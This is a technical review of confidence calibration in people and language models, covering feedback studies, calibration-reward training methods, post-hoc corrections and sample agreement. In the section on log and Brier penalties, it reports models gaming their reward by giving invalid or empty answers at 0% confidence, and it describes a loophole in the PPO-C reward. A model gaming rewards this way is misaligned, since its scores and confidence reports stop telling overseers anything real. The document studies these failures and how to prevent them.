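A standard formula shows what such a chart can and can't correct. It splits the Brier score into three parts. Let nₖ be the number of answers given confidence cₖ, aₖ the share of those answers that were right, and a the share of all N answers that were right:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is calibration error, the second is discrimination, and the third depends only on how many answers were right. Suppose someone states 90% confidence for half their answers and gets 80% of those right, and states 70% for the other half and gets 60% right. Their Brier score is 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.21. After seeing the chart, they can say 80% and 60% instead, which removes the calibration error. The discrimination term doesn't change, because the chart doesn't show which of their 80% answers are wrong.

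Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, distinguish three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback tells people whether a particular judgement was right. Performance feedback summarises their accuracy, for example by telling them that they are overconfident. Environmental feedback teaches them about the subject, as when a doctor learns that a high fever goes with pneumonia.

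In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal compared outcome feedback with several kinds of performance feedback. People made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Those who received statistics on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly because they became less overconfident, but their discrimination did not improve. Those who received statistics on their discrimination did not improve in either calibration or discrimination.

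Stone and Opel discuss a contrary result from Sharp, Cutler and Penrod, who found that performance feedback improved discrimination but did not change calibration. Participants had to produce their own answers, and the analysis dropped the questions they skipped, more than a third of the total. The feedback may also have led people to use more levels of confidence, which can raise a discrimination score without any real gain.

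In their own experiment, Stone and Opel tested performance and environmental feedback on a single subject, art history. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence and left discrimination unchanged. Environmental feedback, which taught people about the subject, improved discrimination but made them more overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 training experiment fits this pattern only partly, because training improved both discrimination and calibration. But people who had studied samples of European and American handwriting could tell them apart 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people who had not. The task was easier for them, so the hard-easy effect could account for their better calibration.

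Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration outside the laboratory. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, report that American forecasters gave reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Forecasters learn within a day or so whether they were right, then forecast the same kind of event again. Their record shows that people can be well calibrated, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because forecasters also know a great deal about the weather.

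*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest randomised test. In four yearly tournaments between 2011 and 2015, volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. Some of them, chosen at random, took a training course of less than an hour. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and discrimination. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The benefit extended to new questions on many political and economic topics, which is more transfer than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found. However, the course mixed advice on confidence with advice on how to forecast, and the overall Brier score doesn't separate calibration from discrimination.

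### A reward for the true probability

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for correct answers, regardless of the confidence it states. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p at any stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With the outcome o equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

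reward = o − (c − o)²

The expected reward is then

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states the true probability and negative otherwise. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 points if it states 60% and 0.24 if it states 95%. When the stated confidence is correct, only p² remains, and it grows with p, so the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

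Under RLCR, the incentive to be accurate is weaker on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under ordinary RLVR but only 0.0075 under RLCR.

Some proper scoring rules do not preserve the incentive to answer correctly. The logarithmic score, another common choice, gives a penalty of −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. For any given answer, a model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. But the penalty has no upper limit, and this changes which answer has the highest expected reward. The table shows the expected reward for a model that always states its true chance.

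| Chance of being right | Ordinary RLVR | With Brier penalty | With log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the log penalty, a model that is 50% sure expects to lose points by giving its best answer. It can avoid the loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. This trick beats an honest attempt unless the model has about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for right answers would lower that threshold but never remove it. If right answers earn λ points, each small rise in p changes the best expected reward at the rate

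λ + ln(p / (1 − p))

which is negative whenever p is small enough. For the Brier penalty with λ = 1, the rate is 2p, which is never negative.

Damani and colleagues confirmed the danger in a small experiment. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the log penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which produced perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02. However, the prompt had presented the invalid answer as an alternative, so the model did not have to discover it. When the researchers used the log penalty on ordinary factual questions, the model kept answering and did only slightly worse than with the Brier penalty.

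Training with only a Brier penalty can also fail. In an experiment that removed the reward for right answers, accuracy fell to zero because an empty answer with 0% confidence received the maximum score.

### RLCR inside and outside its training domain

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. The table compares this model with one trained by ordinary RLVR, both alone and with a second network that learned to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

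| | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Six other tests: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's results match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point, but it nearly eliminated the calibration error (ECE) and made the model's stated confidence useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from the analysis that the RLCR model writes. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip it.

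On the six other tests, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science, RLCR's discrimination was almost as good as on HotpotQA, but its calibration was much worse. Its ECE of 0.21 was less than half of RLVR's but still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. On one of the six tests, RLVR's uniformly high confidence looked well calibrated, but only because all the models got about 90% of the questions right.

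The gains were smaller in other settings. After training on mathematics, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics, compared with 0.47 for RLVR, and 0.60 on other subjects, compared with 0.52. When Qwen3 8B was trained on HotpotQA, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for RLVR, and its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.53.

### Feedback without an answer key

RLCR needs questions whose answers a program can check, but preference training mostly uses open-ended requests, with a reward model scoring the responses. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour high confidence scores, and proposed two remedies for preference training.

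The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm). The researchers attach a random high and a random low confidence score to each answer in the preference data. With R for the reward model's score and σ for the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, the loss is

L = −ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

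This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the answers people chose and low confidence on the answers they rejected.

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. A program removes the confidence score from the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and compares this score r with a running average m of recent scores. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

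reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 3 earns 5 points with full confidence and 1 point with zero confidence. An answer that scores 0 loses 1 point with full confidence and earns 1 point with zero confidence.

Neither remedy trains the model to state a true probability. The PPO-M training signal indicates only which of two confidence levels is better. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy is to state full confidence when the answer will probably score above the running average and zero confidence otherwise. The model can also avoid the penalty for even a very bad answer by stating zero confidence, because the reward then equals the running average.

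Both methods made modest improvements. The table shows averages over the six tests that Llama 3 8B answered without written reasoning. The training prompts for all three versions included requests for confidence.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Accuracy held up, so the model did not exploit the loophole. Scores on a test of conversation also stayed close to those after standard RLHF. But AUROC only returned to about 0.551, its value before preference training. The remedies mainly kept the reward model from making AUROC worse, and they lowered stated confidence somewhat.

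### Training the number directly

Supervised training can use the Brier score too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question, check the answer, and then look at the probability qᵢ that the model assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. The loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from those probabilities:

L = Σᵢ qᵢ (o − i/100)²

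If the true chance of being right is 66.7%, the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67. Right and wrong outcomes on many similar questions move the stated confidence towards the true chance, so the method doesn't need to estimate that chance. Earlier training methods estimated a target for each question, in one case by sampling 100 answers.

Li and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions each, which took about four minutes on four graphics cards. The table shows results on new HotpotQA questions and average results on four other tests, which cover school mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

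| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Four other tests: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Both measures improved in all three models, on familiar and unfamiliar questions, but Qwen remained badly overconfident and Ministral's AUROC on the test of multi-step reasoning stayed close to chance. Training also improved Llama's confidence ratings when it had to say "high", "medium" or "low", which it had not practised. Its average AUROC on these ratings rose from 0.572 to 0.651.

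ConfTuner can also train a model to rate another model's answers. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to rate GPT-4o had an average ECE of 0.097 on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Average AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628, but about three-quarters of that gain came from one of the five tests. Since Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal states, it must have based its ratings on the text of the question and answer. Confidence training may therefore partly teach a model to recognize questions and answers where errors are common, rather than to read its own uncertainty.

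### When a model never tries a low number

Reinforcement learning rewards only the answers a model samples, so if every sampled answer has a confidence of 95%, the rewards provide no evidence that 30% would have scored better. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models are normally close to this situation. They sampled ten answers per problem from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 50%, and confidence was concentrated near the top of the scale for wrong answers too.

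They also worked out how this slows learning. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states confidence i, uᵢ the expected reward for stating it, and ū the average reward over everything the model might state. The push that training gives to the logit (the raw score) of i is

push on i = πᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

Training gives hardly any push towards a number that the model rarely states, even if stating it would score much better. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of getting a question right and can state only 95% or 20%. Under the Brier penalty, stating 20% scores 0.56 points better on average. If the model states each number half the time, the push towards 20% is 0.14. If it states 95% in 99 cases out of 100, the push is 0.006, about 25 times smaller. At that rate, there is a 92% chance that all the answers in a sampled group of eight state 95%.

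The same factor appears in ConfTuner's loss, since qᵢ is also the probability of stating i. ConfTuner includes every number in each calculation, so it never misses the low ones by chance, but it also has only a weak effect on the probabilities of numbers the model almost never states.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, the model's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly shifted probability among a few numbers it used often. Its accuracy was far lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but the drop in its mean confidence was only about a quarter as large.

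Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 answers and calculate the share that are right, q. The confidence target for each answer is halfway between this share and the answer's own outcome:

target = 0.5q + 0.5o

If 20 of the 50 answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 70% and each wrong one a target of 20%. Across all 50 answers, the targets average 40%, which is the model's actual success rate. Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 answers are right or all 50 are wrong, so 61% of the targets are 0% or 100%. The researchers select equal numbers of answers for every target value so that the model trains on the whole scale. They train the confidence number on all the selected answers but the reasoning only on the right ones, to keep the model from learning to imitate its own mistakes.

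The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight other tests.

| Training | Mathematics: right | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
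| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination had the best ECE and AUROC on both groups of tests. But RLCR alone raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824, so the shortage of answers with low stated confidence seems mainly to slow learning rather than prevent it.

CalibSFT also improved the average ECE and AUROC of four other methods that reward confidence. One of them, ReDoubt, first trains the model to answer and then trains only its confidence. Another, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence number separately. On the tests outside mathematics, CalibSFT lowered the ECE of the five methods by 5 to 31 points but raised their AUROC by only 1 to 5 points.

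DCPO's confidence reward can encourage overconfidence because it uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target. Like CalibSFT's, that target mixes the group's success rate with the answer's own outcome. Suppose the two are weighted equally, and the model gets 60% of its answers to a question right but can't tell which ones. The target is then 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones. Stating 60%, the true rate, minimises the average squared distance, but stating 80% minimises the average absolute distance.

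### Reading confidence from two reserved tokens

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the problem is having the model write a number at all. Sampling the number adds random error. If a model should state 60% but states 40% half the time and 80% the other half, its average is right, but its expected Brier score is 0.04 worse than if it always stated 60%. Sampling also makes it impossible to calculate directly how a small change in the network would change the stated confidence, so training has to apply the calibration penalty through a reward.

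Their method, CREDO, sets aside two tokens, H and L, that have no other use. When the model reaches the place for its confidence, a program reads the probabilities of the two tokens and calculates

confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

Training moves this value directly towards the same kind of mixed target that CalibSFT uses, while ordinary reinforcement learning improves the answers. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the model's confidence, on the theory that the model learns more from surprising results.

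The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics and on programming, then counted how many different cut-offs each version's confidence values allowed. A program that accepts only answers above a confidence cut-off can't set that cut-off more finely than those values allow.

| | Mathematics: usable cut-offs | Right in the most confident half | Programming: usable cut-offs | Right in the most confident half |
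|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 21 | 92.7% | 17 | 79.7% |
| RLCR | 15 | 95.2% | 12 | 80.9% |
| DCPO | 22 | 95.8% | 10 | 86.3% |
| CREDO | 372 | 98.6% | 932 | 88.5% |

RLCR and DCPO directly rewarded calibration, but models trained with them still stated only about one or two dozen distinct confidence values. In programming, the DCPO model gave half of its answers its highest confidence.

Part of the missing detail was already present in the other models' probabilities. Fan and colleagues replaced each sampled confidence number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. In mathematics, this average separated right from wrong answers better than the single number did, raising the ordinary RLVR model's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, while its ECE hardly changed (0.199 against 0.192).

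CREDO avoids the ceiling without removing it. Its confidence is a token probability, so only someone who can read the output layer can get it, and a user would see it only if the application displayed it.

### Which lessons from people hold for models

Feedback quickly corrects the level of confidence in both people and models. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers got almost all of their improvement from the first round of feedback, and training with ConfTuner took only 2,000 graded answers.

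In people, performance feedback improved calibration but did not change discrimination. Damani and colleagues found much the same in one experiment with a model. They used a Brier reward to train only the analysis and stated confidence of the finished RLVR model, leaving its answers unchanged. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Training can also improve discrimination in models, however. RLCR, which trains answers and confidence together, reached an AUROC of 0.69, and ConfTuner improved discrimination with a loss applied only to the confidence number.

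The models may have gained more than people did because they received a different kind of feedback. A calibration chart shows people how often they were right when they said 90%, but not which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. RLCR and ConfTuner grade every answer separately, which is outcome feedback. People in Benson and Önkal's experiment made 220 forecasts in all, whereas the RLCR training graded about 640,000 answers (32 for each of 20,000 questions). With that many outcomes, a model can learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. None of these methods gives the model a summary of its own past calibration, the kind of feedback that worked for people.

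People who learned about art history without feedback on their confidence became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but also more overconfident. RLVR, which also gave no feedback on confidence, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points. The model then stated about 100% confidence every time, so its stated confidence could not show whether it had learned to recognize its own errors.

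With both methods, calibration transferred only partly to new tasks. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 elsewhere, and ConfTuner's in Llama was 0.04 and 0.13. This is probably because a model learns a level of confidence that suits the difficulty of its training questions. RLCR's discrimination transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere. Calibration can also transfer better than discrimination. After CalibSFT alone, Qwen3 8B's ECE outside mathematics fell by almost half, but its AUROC there dropped below that of the untrained model.

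## Correcting stated confidence after the answer

Few people who rely on a model can retrain it, but anyone who has graded a sample of its answers can correct the confidence it states in later ones. A program replaces each stated confidence c with a corrected value g(c), where the function g is fitted to the graded answers. Rewording the request, rating rival answers and steering the network also avoid retraining, but they change how the model produces c.

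### Three correction formulas

The usual functions are older than today's language models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared them on networks that classify images and documents, and Shen applied three of them to the confidence stated by his eleven small tuned models. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both start from the log odds of the stated confidence:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

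The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns log odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant T, while Platt scaling multiplies them by a constant a and adds a constant b:

temperature scaling: g(c) = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: g(c) = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Isotonic regression picks the function g that has the smallest squared error on the graded answers, Σᵢ (g(cᵢ) − oᵢ)², among all functions that never decrease. The function doesn't have to follow a fixed formula.

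A stated confidence of 95% has log odds of 2.94. Temperature scaling with T = 3 divides the log odds by 3, which lowers the confidence to 73%. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −4 subtracts 4 from the log odds, which lowers 95% to 26% and 90% to 14%. Suppose a model stated 85%, 90% and 95% equally often and was right 60%, 75% and 70% of the time, respectively. Isotonic regression replaces 85% with 60%, and both 90% and 95% with 72.5%, because it can't give the 95% answers a lower value than the 90% answers.

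### Why the ranking stays the same

Shen proves that a strictly increasing correction g can't improve discrimination. g(cᵢ) is greater than g(cⱼ) exactly when cᵢ is greater than cⱼ, and ties remain ties. AUROC depends only on these comparisons between right and wrong answers, so it can't change. Any cut-off on the corrected confidence also selects the same answers as a matching cut-off on the original confidence, so a program that accepts a given share of answers makes the same mistakes as before.

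Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing. Platt scaling is too if a is positive, as it was for all 22 combinations of model and test in the study. Isotonic regression can create new ties, and it reduced the average number of different confidence values from about 20 to about five. In the worst cases, it gave every answer the same value.

A low ECE after correction is therefore weak evidence that the confidence scores are useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which tested models that interpret another network's internal states, found that corrections brought ECE close to zero even for the least informative scores. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling tended to squeeze varied scores into a narrow range, and concludes that this destroys their power to discriminate. But Platt scaling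 with a positive slope *a* keeps the scores in the same order. A narrow range more likely means that the original scores contained little information about which answers were right.

### Why temperature scaling stops at 50%

Temperature scaling has a further limit. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always above 50% and its accuracy is below 50%. All the log odds are then positive, and they stay positive after division by any T, so every corrected confidence is still above 50%. Since ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy,

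ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge correctly while stating about 94% confidence on average. Temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.245 at any temperature. Platt scaling doesn't have this limit because its intercept, b, can make the log odds negative, which puts confidence below 50%.

| Model and test | Right | ECE as stated | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | AUROC as stated |
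|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 12B, science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, misconceptions | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.629 |

After Platt scaling, Gemma 3 1B's average confidence is within three points of its accuracy, which is close to chance. A user would learn that only about a quarter of the model's answers are correct, but couldn't tell which ones, because the confidence scores barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.516).

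In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was 100, the highest Shen allowed. He writes that the resulting ECE was within one point of the theoretical minimum in all eight, but his figures show gaps of 1.5 to 3 points in three of them, including this one. These gaps don't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions, where temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008. If the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly, as its other scores suggest, the minimum for temperature scaling would be about 0.30.

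The limit applies to a single stated number. When a temperature acts on the probabilities of K answer options, as in the early experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, a very high temperature moves each probability towards 1/K, so with four options confidence can fall to 25%.

### Corrections for one model and one task

A correction fitted to one set of questions depends on how hard those questions were. Qwen2.5 7B got 88% of the science questions right and 69% of the questions about misconceptions. If the model stated 95% confidence every time, a correction fitted to the science questions would lower that to 88%, which is 19 points too high for the misconception questions. The best temperature for this model was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on the misconception questions.

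Knowing the task isn't enough to choose a good temperature either. Among the 14 combinations that temperature scaling could handle, average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for everything, 0.155 with one for each test, and 0.072 with one for each model on each test. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, likewise found that corrections transferred unevenly between datasets and between models.

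### Which models could answer alone

Corrected confidence is most useful for deciding when a model may answer alone and when a person should take over. Shen wanted 95% confidence that the true error rate among the accepted answers was within a set limit, not just a low error rate on past questions.

For each cut-off, his procedure counts the graded answers above it, n, and the errors among them, k. It then finds the error rate r for which

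P(at most k errors in n answers) = 0.05

This r is the Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate. Because the procedure tries several cut-offs and could pick one that passed by chance, it divides the 0.05 by the number of cut-offs. It accepts the lowest cut-off whose upper limit is within the budget. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the graded ones.

Each model had 200 graded questions per test. If all 200 answers were above a single cut-off, a budget of 20% would allow at most 30 errors (15%), and a budget of 10% would allow at most 12 (6%). With several cut-offs, the limits are stricter. At the 20% budget, only three of the 22 combinations passed.

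| Model and test | Questions answered alone | Wrong among those | Wrong among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

On the science questions, the two Qwen models passed mainly because they made few errors. Stated confidence made a real difference only in the last row, where holding back more than half of the answers lowered the error rate by seven points. In that test, one model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence with a stated confidence of 90%. The procedure lowered this to 69.6%, just below the cut-off of 70.2%, and referred the question to a person.

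No combination passed at the 10% budget, partly because there were few graded answers. Qwen2.5 14B was wrong on only 8% of the science questions, but showing with this method that its error rate is below 10% would take roughly 700 graded answers, even with a single cut-off.

Cut-offs chosen on science questions also failed on the questions about misconceptions, where all five models tested exceeded the 20% budget by 1 to 31 points. Correcting the confidence separately for each test brought Gemma 3 12B within one point of the budget but left Llama 3.1 8B about 30 points over. No rescaling could help Llama, because its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

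### Replacing the number with agreement

If the stated number contains too little information, a program can ignore it and ask the same question several times. With K sampled answers, the confidence is

agreement = (samples that give the most common answer) / K

For open questions, the program first has to group answers that mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* sampled 50 answers per question and mostly used another language model to reduce each to a short form. When base models answered directly, the agreement among their answers closely matched their accuracy, even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. In tuned models, agreement was often higher than accuracy.

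The paper's explanation is again that pretraining removes any error that a simple adjustment would fix. To make that adjustment, the model must predict its answer before it starts writing, which it usually can't do for a mathematics problem that it has to work through. Even base models were poorly calibrated on these problems, often because the most common answer was right far more often than the agreement among the answers suggested.

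Measuring agreement takes more compute with each added sample, especially in a reasoning model, which generates a long chain of working every time. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra samples help, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also tested a combined score, the average of agreement and the mean confidence stated in the most common answer. The table shows AUROC.

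| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining sample agreement with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either measure alone did with eight. This is probably because two samples can only agree or disagree, so many answers get the same agreement score, and stated confidence can break these ties. It can't break any if the model states 95% every time, so the gain may well be smaller in models that state high confidence in almost every answer.

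### When every sample repeats the same error

Agreement between samples can also cluster near its maximum. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was slightly more accurate.

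The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. Both models got 48% right, but GPT-4.1's average agreement was 89% and the smaller model's was 82%. Some of the agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions, which shuffling the options can reduce.

Models can also repeat the same wrong answer to familiar questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) sampled three additional answers to trivia questions from a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model. All three agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, while asking each model afterwards how likely its answer was to be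 true gave 0.920 and 0.959. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors.

Reward-based training is a likely cause of high stated confidence, because it can concentrate a model's probability on a single answer. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question, used a program to group similar answers, and measured the share of questions on which all ten fell into one group. The share was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. It was only 5.5% for a tuned Llama model, 1.0% for a tuned Mistral model and 0.5% for Tülu 3, so the effect depends heavily on the model and its training. The share also depends on the grouping method. In the main test, it was 40% when the program compared wording and 79% when it compared numerical representations of meaning.

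Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors of tuned models and found that 68% persisted in Mistral 7B and 72% in Qwen3 8B. Agreement among the samples separated these errors from confident right answers with AUROCs of only 0.535 and 0.516. But the test included only answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. A three-token answer that meets this threshold has a probability of at least 86%, so most samples will repeat it whether it is right or wrong. The result therefore shows only that agreement can't reliably separate right from wrong answers when their token probabilities are already high.

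Reasoning makes repeated errors more likely too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, taking eight samples per problem. For a problem with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, he calculated the chance that two of them match:

chance of a match = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

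If four of six wrong samples give one answer and the other two give another, the share of pairs that agree is (12 + 2) / 30 = 0.47. With thinking on, the average share rose in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13, but the share of problems on which most samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14%. Thinking therefore leaves fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to detect by checking whether samples agree.

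*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the extreme case, in which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all make the same mistake. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, these errors did not become rarer as models grew, although other errors did. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning, separated these repeated errors from right answers with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the samples don't disagree, and it means that a correction based only on semantic entropy has to give a unanimous wrong answer the same confidence as a unanimous right one.

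When a model repeats an error, a second model can disagree with it. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answer, and combined it with a probe on the first model. For Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. The method requires graded answers and access to both models' internal states. Two models can also make the same mistake. Ding found that the smaller GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance.
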